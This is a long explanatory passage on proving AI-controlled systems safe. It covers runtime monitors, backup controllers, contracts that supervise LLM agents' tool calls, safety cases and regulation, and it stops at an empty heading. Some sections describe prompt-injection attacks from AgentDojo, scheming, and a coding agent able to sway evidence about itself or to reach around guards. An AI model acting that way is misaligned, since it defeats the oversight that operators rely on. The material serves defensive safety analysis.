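Most of the people who found these faults consider verification worthwhile. Fonseca and colleagues spent months looking for protocol errors in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar and found none, which is fairly strong evidence of its value. They counted 12 protocol errors in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing bug totals between the two groups, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. They also mention an earlier test of 11 compilers that found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in the verified compiler CompCert. According to kirancodes.me, none of CompCert's bugs were in its verified optimisation steps.

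Fonseca and colleagues give a plausible reason for this. A verified component can violate its proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake in the code and a fault in the specification or verifier hides that particular mistake. The cases from 2026 fit this quite well. In both Libcrux and the SP1 instruction with contradictory assumptions, the code was correct even though the specifications were wrong. The exception is SP1's jump instruction, which had an error in its code and no theorem that could have caught it.

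The lean-zip result is weaker evidence than it might seem from the 105 million runs. The fuzzers checked for crashes and memory faults, and a memory-safe language prevents most memory faults without any theorem about compression. A program that returned the wrong data without crashing might have passed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about Lean as a programming language than about the proof that decompression reverses compression.

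These cases are not a random sample of verified software, either. Fonseca and colleagues chose three prototypes and focused on their code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere in the trusted base. Kobeissi examined libcrux after a user had reported wrong output, and Gunton's audit began with a failed test. The example in *Pre-QED* is invented. People who trust a proof also tend to look for faults outside it, which by itself would make faults seem more common there. So the finding that 11 of 16 bugs were in connecting code can't be used to estimate how often future failures will occur there.

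Testing that code first is still reasonable, since it is small and no proof covers it. In Moon and Varshney's agent framework, the obvious place to start is the unverified code that turns the language model's text into an action. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that skip the proved code. They duplicate and reorder network messages, interrupt writes to disk, and give the verifier programs it should reject. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but miss the assertion that repeats its own condition, the verifier that reports success when interrupted, and the Verdi server that runs out of memory.

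## Checking the assumptions while the system runs

The assumptions behind a proof can be true when a system starts and become false later, for example because a gauge wears out, somebody fits a second inlet to the tank, or a provider replaces the AI. Engineers therefore add monitors, which are programs that compare what the running system does with what the proof assumed. A monitor can test an assumption only if it is stated precisely, but Li and colleagues found that the proofs they surveyed rarely state their assumptions in a testable form.

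### A test derived from the proof

ModelPlex, the method Mitsch and Platzer (2018) present in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, tests whether the latest measurements fit the model that was proved safe. In ordinary software, it may be enough to monitor the safety property itself and suspend the program when it fails. Mitsch and Platzer point out that this doesn't work for physical machines, because nobody can reverse a collision. Likewise, an alarm that goes off when the tank passes 100 litres goes off after the tank has already spilled into the yard.

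The safety proof shows that every modelled step α preserves an invariant J. The monitor tests whether the model has a step from the last measured state to the new one. In differential dynamic logic, this condition is

⟨α⟩(x⁺ = x)

Here α starts from the last measured state, and x⁺ is the new measurement. The formula is true if at least one run of α ends in a state equal to x⁺. If J held in the last measured state and the test passes, J still holds, because a run of α can produce the new state and every run of α preserves J. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies ModelPlex to a safety model for self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at run time with real measurements.

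Searching for a suitable run would take too long on a moving machine, so ModelPlex reduces the formula to plain arithmetic in advance and proves that the reduction is correct. For the tank with its filter, the result is

(ℓ + u ≤ 100 ∧ ℓ⁺ = ℓ + u) ∨ (ℓ + u > 100 ∧ ℓ⁺ = ℓ)

The monitor checks that the level rose by exactly u, the amount the AI proposed, if the proposal fitted, and stayed the same if it didn't. Suppose the level is 60 litres, the AI proposes 10, and a second inlet adds another 5. The new level is 75 instead of 70, so the alarm goes off while there is still room for 25 litres. The monitor has to record u for this to work. Without it, any level from 60 to 100 would pass, because some possible proposal would account for it.

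Real gauges are not exact. If the gauge is always within 1 litre of the true level, the earlier reading may be 1 litre too low and the later one 1 litre too high. The monitor must therefore accept a difference of up to 2 litres between the predicted and measured levels:

|m⁺ − (m + v)| ≤ 2

where m and m⁺ are successive readings and v is the inflow that the filter allowed. A second inlet that adds 5 litres in a minute always fails this test, since the difference is at least 3. The filter also has to use a limit of 99 litres, in case its reading is 1 litre low.

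In Mitsch and Platzer's simulations, the monitors classified every step correctly when the sensors were perfect. For a water tank with sensor error, about 6% of the steps the monitor accepted should have raised an alarm, and the monitor raised an alarm on about 7% of the steps it should have accepted.

### Slow leaks and constant errors

A hidden inlet that adds 1 litre a minute can pass this test every time. The test compares only two readings at a time, so small errors can accumulate. Mitsch and Platzer prove that after n steps the true value may differ from the predicted one by as much as 2Δ(n + 1), where Δ is the largest sensor error. For the tank, the difference could reach 22 litres after ten minutes.

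Their remedy is to carry forward the range of levels consistent with the earlier readings. Suppose the filter's model includes no inflow, but the hidden inlet adds 1 litre a minute and the gauge happens to be exact.

| Minute | Reading | Levels this reading allows | Levels the history allows | Levels both allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 49 to 51 | No history yet | 49 to 51 |
| 1 | 51 | 50 to 52 | 49 to 51 | 50 to 51 |
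| 2 | 52 | 51 to 53 | 50 to 51 | 51 |
| 3 | 53 | 52 to 54 | 51 | None |

In the third minute, no possible level fits all the readings, and the alarm goes off.

Even this test assumes that the gauge stays within its declared error. If the gauge always reads 2 litres low, the error cancels when the monitor subtracts one reading from the next, so the readings look normal until the tank is full. Once it is full, the gauge reads 98 where the monitor predicts 99. That difference is within the tolerance, so the test on pairs of readings never fails, even if a litre spills every minute. The test that carries the range forward does fail, but if it starts from a reading of 93 and the filter then allows 6 litres, 3 litres have already spilled by the time it fails.

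Mitsch and Platzer leave the problem of faulty sensors to sensor fusion, which compares readings from several sensors. A second gauge would reveal the error before the tank was full, unless both gauges were wrong in the same way.

### A backup controller

The usual way to keep the machine safe after an alarm is a design called Simplex. A capable but unverified controller runs the machine, a simpler verified controller stands by, and a switch puts the backup in charge when necessary. Zheng and colleagues recommend this arrangement for machines that use large AI models. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex monitors to Simplex switches, but notes that the monitors check the physical part of the model as well as the controller's commands.

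The switch has to act while the backup can still succeed. A state is recoverable if the backup can keep the machine safe from there. The switch may leave the AI in charge until the next check only if every state the machine could reach before the backup takes effect is recoverable.

Suppose the AI controls the tank's valve directly and can let in up to r = 12 litres a minute. The backup closes the valve, which takes half a minute (d), and water may flow at the full rate until it is shut. The switch checks the level every half minute (T). It may leave the AI in charge only if

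ℓ + r(T + d) ≤ 100

so it must switch at any level above 88 litres. If it switched only above 94, which leaves room for the closing valve but not for the wait until the next check, the AI could pass a check at 94 and reach 100 by the next one. Another 6 litres would enter while the valve closed. The faulty car controller made a similar mistake, since it left room for the next period of driving but not for stopping afterwards.

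The backup also depends on assumptions. Closing the valve doesn't help if a second inlet set off the alarm. Gopinath therefore argues that the backup's guarantee must not simply rely on the assumption whose failure triggered the switch.

| Failed assumption | A backup that depends on it | A backup that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No other inflow | Close the AI's valve | Open a large enough drain |
| The gauge is accurate | Use a stricter filter with the same gauge | Close the valve whatever the gauge shows |
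| The valve closes on command | Close the valve | Shut off the supply further up the pipe |

An alarm often doesn't show which assumption failed. If a tank's gauge reads five litres more than expected, the cause could be a second inlet, a leaking valve or a bad gauge. The backup then has to be safe under every remaining explanation, for example by shutting off the supply and opening the drain.

Mitsch and Platzer prove two results about recovery. If the controller issues a bad command, the backup can replace it before it takes effect, and the invariant survives. The result is weaker if the physical world departs from the model. The invariant would have survived if the backup had acted when the departure began, but the departure can be detected only later, from measurements. Engineers therefore need a margin for whatever can happen before detection, and to set it they must declare a limit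 even for disturbances they hope will never occur.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Some assumptions have no yes-or-no test, and a monitor can only estimate from noisy data how likely they are to hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine such estimates into a single confidence that the whole proof applies. They calibrate each monitor on earlier data, so that when it reports 0.9, the assumption should hold about 90% of the time. If the proof needs all n assumptions and Mᵢ is the confidence in assumption i, the simplest combination is the product

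C = M₁ · M₂ · … · Mₙ

An average would be a poor choice here. If one assumption certainly holds and another has certainly failed, the average is 0.5, even though the proof doesn't apply.

The product is correct if the failures are independent. The table shows what happens when they are not, for two assumptions that each hold with probability 0.9. The last column is for designs that need only one of the two to hold, such as a tank with two gauges and a way to tell which one works.

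| How the failures are related | Both hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Always together | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Never together | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Ruchkin and colleagues describe independence as a conservative assumption unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. That is right for the last column, where a frost that disables both gauges reduces the probability from 0.99 to 0.90. But when the proof needs both assumptions, a shared cause means that multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that both hold, which is safe. The product is too high when the assumptions tend to fail at different times. For ten assumptions that each hold with probability 0.9, the product is 0.35, but if exactly one of the ten is false at any given time, the probability that all ten hold is zero.

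The tests used a car that has to get up a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, with two assumptions each. For the car, the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual frequency of safe runs was 0.285 and 0.241 for the separate monitors and 0.129 for the product of their confidences. For the underwater vehicle, the product (0.107) barely improved on the better monitor (0.111). The product could be overconfident, by about 0.18 for both machines in the worst range of predictions. Squaring it removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but more than doubled the average gap, and it hardly reduced the car's overconfidence.

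Engineers can use these confidences to decide when to switch to a backup. But Gopinath points out that even a calibrated estimate needs evidence that the calibration applies under current conditions, so the confidences are not a weaker form of the theorem.

### Contracts for AI agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, many of whose properties a program can test exactly. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give agents contracts like those for the braking system, with an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G about the agent. Their system, ContrAgent, updates its verdict on each contract after every event:

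- **IDLE:** A has failed permanently, so the contract no longer applies to the agent.
- **FAIL:** G has failed permanently and A has not.
- **ACTIVE:** Neither of these has happened, though the agent may still have something left to do.

A condition has failed permanently if nothing later in the session could satisfy it. Suppose a shop's agent handles refunds. A requires the shop's policy service to supply valid authorisations, and G requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent gets approval and then proposes a $50 refund, the verdict is FAIL, and ContrAgent blocks the refund and tells the agent which rule it broke. If the policy service returns an invalid authorisation, the verdict is IDLE, and the operator knows to repair the service rather than the agent. The system evaluates A first, so a FAIL can become IDLE if the assumption turns out to be false later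 in the session, and blame is final only when the session ends.

A guarantee can also require a later action, such as a confirmation after each refund. The contract stays ACTIVE until the agent sends the confirmation, and becomes FAIL if the session ends first.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must follow written procedures. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model by late 2026.

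| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks, while putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45%. But when Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from many models, the contracts caught only about 75%. Nearly all the misses were violations the contracts didn't cover, so reading the tool calls more accurately would hardly have helped.

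They also replayed AgentDojo's recorded attacks on 22 models. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which web pages and e-mails contain hidden instructions. ContrAgent reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted a certain reply. The contracts used the benchmark's information about which recipients were legitimate for each task, which a real deployment might not have. Xiao and Liu work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent was originally based on.

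A system can break a contract without causing harm. On another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed 25 to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it broke a rule at least once on every one of those tasks. The main reason was a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 19 to 59% of tasks in all four attempts with no violation.

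ContrAgent relies on the agent framework to report every event, so it cannot check effect exclusivity.

### Certificates with versions

Gopinath proposes keeping the assumptions in a maintained record with the proof. For each claim, the record lists the assumptions, the evidence for them, how long and under what conditions that evidence is valid, and what the system may do in the meantime. Each assumption is established, violated or unknown, and missing or outdated evidence makes it unknown. ContrAgent, by contrast, uses the same verdict, ACTIVE, for an assumption that holds and one that nobody has been able to check.

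Evidence can become outdated quickly. In one of Gopinath's examples, two agents share a budget of 10, and their supervisor signs only totals of up to 5. One agent spends 2, the supervisor signs that total, and the other agent receives permission to act alone. The second agent then spends 6, which the system allows because the new total of 8 is within the budget. The supervisor's signed record still shows 2.

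A certificate in this scheme belongs to a version, k, which fixes the model of the system, the assumptions Aᵏ, and the required and permitted behaviours. Since a new version takes over a system that is already running, the proof has to start from the history H so far:

Lᵏ_min(H) ⊆ Lᵏ_system(H | Aᵏ) ⊆ Lᵏ_max(H)

The system must keep every capability it still needs and be able to do only what is permitted. If the owner reduces the tank's limit from 100 litres to 80 while it holds 90, the new invariant is immediately false. Somebody has to drain the tank to 80 litres or less before the new certificate can apply. A new version must also carry over unfinished obligations, and it cannot erase an earlier violation.

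What engineers have to recheck depends on what changed. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) describes a version record that lists which results still apply after an update and which need new evidence. For the proofs about AI agents, such a record could look like this:

| Change | What still applies | What needs checking again |
|---|---|---|
| New AI model | Proofs that hold for every proposal, if the interface is the same | Any result that depends on how the old model behaved, and whether the new one can find a way around the guard |
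| New tool | Results about the guard's existing actions | The list of actions and outcomes, the proof for the new action, effect exclusivity, and what the tool makes possible in combination with others |
| New permission | Proofs about how the guard's code applies the old policy | The policy, the list of credentials, and every coalition that includes the agent |

*GenOS* (2026) proposes a certificate for each replacement of a prompt, model, tool or agent. The certificate labels each check that guards an action as sound, as having a known limit on wrong approvals, or as unsupported, so a reader can tell a proof from an estimate.

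But operators may not know that the model has changed. *Governable Individuals* (2026) observes that companies increasingly serve robot models from their own infrastructure and can replace a model without changing its name. Operators would then not know to recheck a filter that relies on the old model's pattern of proposals, like the one in Zhong and Zhu's two-server example.

Gopinath's main theorem limits how much engineers have to prove again when a component changes. Suppose each component at the bottom of a hierarchy preserves its own invariant and meets its specification. Suppose also that, for each parent, engineers can prove from its immediate children's specifications alone that its rules for combining their steps preserve its own invariant and meet its own specification. Then the whole hierarchy preserves every invariant and meets the specification at the top. The proof is by induction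 from the bottom up and works for any depth. Engineers can replace a component with another that provably meets the same specification, without reproving anything above it. But if a component gains an e-mail tool, it can have effects that its old specification doesn't include, and the parent's proof doesn't cover those effects.

### Between one check and the next

A check shows that an assumption held at one moment, but the assumption may no longer hold when the agent acts. Suppose an agent is allowed to delete an old database backup if a newer one exists. The monitor finds the newer backup, a colleague deletes it a second later, and the agent then deletes the old one. The next check detects that the assumption is false, but by then both backups are gone. ContrAgent can withhold a tool's result from the agent, but Xiao and colleagues note that this doesn't undo what the tool did.

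More frequent checks shorten the gap between a check and the action that relies on it, but they don't close it. Gopinath concludes that periodic monitoring cannot protect an assumption that can fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action. A lock can protect the assumption that a newer backup exists if the system locks that backup, confirms that it exists, and deletes the old one before releasing the lock. This works only if everyone who can delete backups has to respect the lock, which is again an assumption about who can act.

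Stopping the agent can also cause harm. Suppose an agent opens a company's firewall for maintenance and has to close it afterwards. If a monitor detects a problem and halts the agent before it does, the firewall stays open. Baheri and Wei's risk bounds require a safe stop, and none exists in that state. The engineers could add a backup program that closes the firewall whenever the agent halts. But the program needs its own credentials for the firewall, so they have to declare it as another agent and prove that it cannot lock out the people doing the maintenance.

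## How safety cases and sector rules declare the boundary

In dangerous industries, engineers use a safety case to set out their reasoning about whether the evidence, such as a proof, a gauge calibration and a month of monitor logs, together justifies running a machine. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition, under which a safety case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". By this definition, a safety case without a boundary is incomplete.

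### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Lee and colleagues count formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, which also include expert judgement and field data.

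For the tank, the top claim might be that the yard stays dry for the next year while the AI proposes inflows. The rule of Li and colleagues connects the tank's theorem to this claim, but it needs two supporting claims. The proof is evidence for the first, that the theorem is true of the model, but not for the second, that the boundary assumptions are true of the yard.

Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety framework for placing evidence directly under a claim, with no argument between them. A case that cited the tank's proof directly under "the yard stays dry" would have the same fault, and a reader could not see where the assumptions were used.

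A defeater is a stated reason why a claim could be false or why an argument might fail to support it. Each entry in the tank's declared boundary creates at least one defeater.

| Boundary entry | Defeater | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | The tank is already overfull at the start | A measurement by hand before switching on |
| Actions | A command for u litres delivers more than u | Measured deliveries at several settings |
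| Channels | The AI can open the valve without the filter | A list of everyone and everything that holds the valve's credentials |
| Agents | The caretaker tops up the tank with a hose | A lock on the tap, and a record of who has the key |
| Sensing | The gauge reads low | Comparison with a dipstick at several levels |
| Timing | The valve stays open for more than a minute | Timed closing tests |
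| Disturbances | Rain gets in through the hatch | An inspection of the hatch seal |
| Property | The tank stands on a slope and spills at 97 litres | Filling it with a measured 100 litres |
| Trusted base | The filter's compiled code differs from the code in the proof | Tests of the compiled filter, or a proof about it |

Some of this evidence lasts much longer than the rest. A measurement by hand establishes the initial level permanently, but the lock on the tap is evidence only until somebody copies the key. The safety case therefore needs dates for its evidence, and runtime monitors for whatever can change between inspections. Engineers can also answer a defeater by changing the machine, perhaps by adding a drain, or by narrowing the claim, perhaps to days when the yard is locked.

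This is much easier to do early. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases tend to concentrate on deployment, whereas those in other industries cover a system from the start of development until its retirement. If engineers write the tank's safety case while designing the tank, they can make sure that only the filter ever holds the valve's credentials, instead of having to search for other copies afterwards.

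### An assured system that reviewers could not identify

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also included its scaffold (the software that runs the model and passes on its requests), long-term memory, tools and guardrails. DeepMind may have had a description that settled this, but the published case did not include one.

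The two readings lead to different conclusions when somebody connects the model to a new tool, such as a shell. If the assured system is the model alone, the claim still applies to the model but covers little of what it can do with the shell. If the assured system includes the tools, adding the shell creates a different system, and the old tests are no longer enough. A reader who doesn't know which reading was meant can't tell whether the safety case still covers the AI in use.

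### A boundary for a fictional robot maker

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) give an example of a more explicit boundary in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. A fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that share a workspace with people, and it wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its products. The safety case includes a "system-in-context", a description of what the company assures, what it relies on without assuring, and what it leaves out.

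| Assured | Relied on but not assured | Left to other cases or excluded |
|---|---|---|
| The agent as configured: model, scaffold and permissions | The Gemini 2.5 agent as its developer supplies it | Harm from human malice |
| Checks on the code it writes | The internet and the wider network | Harm from mistakes without malice or scheming |
| Changes to the robots that limit the harm bad code can do | The company's other departments, and laws and regulators | Full assurance of the company's cybersecurity |
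| Monitoring for attacks by the agent on other company systems | The person who decides on deployment | |

The model appears in two columns because RobotCorp assures its own configuration of the model, including the permissions, but not the model in general. The DeepMind reviewers could not find this distinction.

RobotCorp's top claim covers malice and mistakes, although the last column lists them as exclusions because the arguments about them belong in other safety cases. The claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The company allows a probability of 1 in 20,000 for malice and 1 in 40,000 each for mistakes and scheming, which add up to 1 in 10,000. Establishing the top claim therefore requires written arguments about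 all three risks.

Barrett and colleagues justify the addition by requiring every harmful scenario to fall into exactly one branch, and they note that nobody has tested this rule on mixed cases. Overlap doesn't invalidate an upper limit, because counting a scenario twice only makes the total too high. But a scenario that falls into no branch is left out of the total, which can make the limit too low. Correct code written to a bad requirement might be such a scenario, depending on whose mistakes count.

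The case is also explicitly limited to a particular model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can only propose code changes, not merge them into the product, until the company has repeated its tests. According to Barrett and colleagues, the safety standards ISO 26262 and UL 4600 impose a similar duty when engineers modify a system.

But the three items on that list, the model version, scaffold and permissions, all describe the agent. The case also depends, for example, on the agent being unable to write to the computers that check its code. That may stop being true, even if none of the three items change, if another department installs a second AI that can write to those computers and exchange messages with the agent. The list should also include whatever the case relies on outside the agent.

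The coding agent can also affect the evidence about itself, since it writes tests, comments and descriptions of its changes. RobotCorp gives this material no weight unless somebody confirms it independently. The safety case and the decision process must also lie outside the agent's permissions, which is another instance of effect exclusivity. Barrett and colleagues admit that so far only a policy keeps the agent out, so a breach might go undetected.

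RobotCorp could not simply reuse DeepMind's safety case, partly because that case was for use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight. A customer who buys the model doesn't get that oversight. Railway suppliers deal with this problem by listing "safety application conditions", which are the assumptions under which their claim about a component holds and the duties of whoever installs it. In Jones's terms, these are rely-conditions. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply them too, and report that developers of the most capable models don't.

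The example shows how to write down a boundary but gives no evidence that a real company could defend one. Barrett and colleagues had gathered no evidence for the new controls, and 17 of the 18 defeaters in their main table were unresolved. One, which they rate as high severity, is that a scaffold, tools and memory might give the agent abilities that the tested model lacked. They could not make a case for deploying the agent as first proposed, so they instead considered whether RobotCorp should pay for further work on the controls.

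### Who declares, who checks, and what reopens the question

A company can draw its boundary wherever it likes in an internal document, but in at least some sectors, regulation gives someone the power to reject it.

| | Who declares the boundary | Who checks it | What change can force a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles (draft UN regulation) | The manufacturer | A government approval authority | A modification of the approved vehicle type |
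| Aviation in the EU | The company seeking approval | The aviation authority | A major change to the approved design |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Often the provider itself, sometimes an outside body | A substantial modification |

### Road vehicles

The boundary for an automated car is its operational design domain, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines as the conditions under which an automated driving feature is designed to operate. A manufacturer might declare, for example, motorways with a central barrier, in daylight and without snow. According to an official text on driver assistance in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because only such a system can handle every situation reasonably expected in its domain without the driver.

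In June 2026, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for such vehicles. The binding regulation, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force as of December 2026. A notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives the countries in the underlying agreement until the end of January 2027 to object, and the draft fails if more than a fifth of them do.

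Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's post from the month before the vote, summarises the main duties under the proposed UN regulation. The manufacturer must show in a safety case that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The approval authority reviews the case and audits whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. The regulation would bind the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, which would recognise one another's approvals. A parallel text for a wider group, including the United States and China, is a template that each country can adopt or ignore.

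Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits a machine that meets too many situations for any fixed list of tests to cover. It also depends heavily on the audit of the manufacturer's scenarios, because a missing scenario won't show up as a failed test.

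An operational design domain specifies fewer conditions than the declared boundary of a proof. It can specify the roads, weather and speeds, but a proof also needs limits on sensor error, delays and the behaviour of everyone else on the road. A car can therefore be well inside its operational design domain but outside the model used to prove it safe. The Cruise car in San Francisco was on an ordinary city street, but its planner did not allow for a collision between two other road users.

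UN vehicle regulations normally require the manufacturer to report changes to an approved vehicle type to the authority, which decides whether the existing approval still holds. This procedure covers new software or a new sensor, but not changes on the road, such as a new kind of electric scooter. For those, the authorities depend on the manufacturer's duty to monitor its cars in service and report significant safety events. EU rules for fully automated vehicles similarly specify which data manufacturers must report from cars in use.

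### Aviation

In November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The AI Act applies to aircraft mainly through aviation law, and EASA's proposal responds to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026.

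In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA calls for evidence that an AI-based system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". The paper also includes performance monitoring and configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. The company seeking approval declares the domain, and the authority examines the evidence.

Aviation engineers have to declare boundaries at more than one level. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the part that contains the neural network. It finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the system into requirements for that part.

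The properties proved of the ACAS Xu networks covered only single advisories and did not rule out near collisions. Someone also has to prove that a network that meets its requirements will keep the aircraft apart, given how they move between advisories.

Under the EU's general certification rules, a change to an approved aircraft design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics that affect airworthiness. Any other change is major and gets much closer scrutiny. Retraining a network could change its advisories anywhere in its domain, so an engineer who wants to classify the retraining as minor needs evidence about the whole domain, not just the encounters that prompted it.

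### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across many sectors, and its strictest general requirements are for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The Act sets the boundary by a system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The definition draws on the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so a provider can't declare a narrow use in the manual while advertising a broader one.

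For high-risk systems, the technical documentation must also describe how the system interacts with any outside hardware or software, including other AI systems. This description is closer to a list of channels than anything in an operational design domain is.

Checks under the EU AI Act are often less independent than those for cars or aircraft. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment.

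A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change, made after the system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes the provider described in advance don't count. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

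This leaves more to judgement than RobotCorp's rule, which requires new tests for every new model version. The provider also has to know that something has changed, and Lee and colleagues note that it may not know when another company maintains the model.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

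Suppose they did apply, and the tank's AI counted as high-risk. Replacing the AI model behind the same filter could be a substantial modification, even though the tank's proof would still hold. Adding a second inlet would invalidate the proof, but the definition of a substantial modification would not clearly cover it, because the inlet changes the yard and not the AI system. The Act requires the provider to monitor the system after sale, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant, and the owner to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. Whether anyone notices the inlet before the tank overflows may therefore depend on whether those instructions say that the AI's valve must be the only source of water.

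## The dispute over guarantees in the open world

Nobody can search a power grid, a city's traffic or a human body as easily as the owner of a tank can walk round the yard and look for a second inlet. Some researchers still want safety proofs for powerful AI systems that act on all of these. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go furthest in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Critics answer that such proofs would describe models of the world too crude to rely on.

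### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check. The AI can remain a black box, because only outputs that pass the verifier reach the world.

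This works like the tank's filter, but on a much larger scale. The examples range from translating computer code to household robots and geoengineering that would stabilise the climate.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked. World models are graded from 0 to 5. At level 0, the assumptions are hidden in the training data. Level 1 is a learned black-box simulator, and level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited. Level 5 needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. Verifiers are graded from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. The lowest of those three is testing with a known limit on how much remains uncovered.

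Their definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect of the AI and its environment that is relevant to the specification. A proof that starts from the model cannot establish that the model is complete, and the same limit applies to the inventories of Wu and colleagues.

They propose several ways to handle doubt about the model. The verifier can use a probability distribution over many models instead of a single one. For people, whose behaviour is hard to predict, the model can contain a set of possible behaviours, and the proof must hold for every one of them. They also give a simple formula for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

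(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the tank's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong each minute. The formula gives 87% for a day and 36% for a week. To reach 99% for a year, ε would have to be below about 1 in 52 million.

The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it from evidence about the yard. A small chance per minute is also a poor description of many modelling errors. A hidden inlet, for example, is either there from the first minute or not there at all.

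### The case against

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered two critics in particular in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). One is Andrew Dickson, whose argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Proofs apply to mathematical models, and no engineered system in the physical world has a proof of how it will behave there. Engineers verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but did not prove that it would land.
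2. The most serious threats from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model precisely enough.
3. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about their starting state, and nobody has such data.
4. AI will not be able to supply the models and data until it is already too dangerous.
5. Given a proof, nobody can easily confirm that it describes the machine in front of them.

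Dickson concludes that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against the major threats in the near term.

The other critic is Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and likes formal verification as one method among several. This argument is about where to spend effort:

1. An AI model with billions of parameters is far too large to verify directly.
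2. Advocates therefore prove that its effects are safe according to a world model.
3. That persuades only people who already accept that the world model is accurate enough, so the difficulty has moved to justifying the world model.
4. Threat modelling, which asks what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't, addresses that difficulty directly.

Hatfield-Dodds concludes that researchers should do the threat modelling instead.

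### Ammann's answers and concessions

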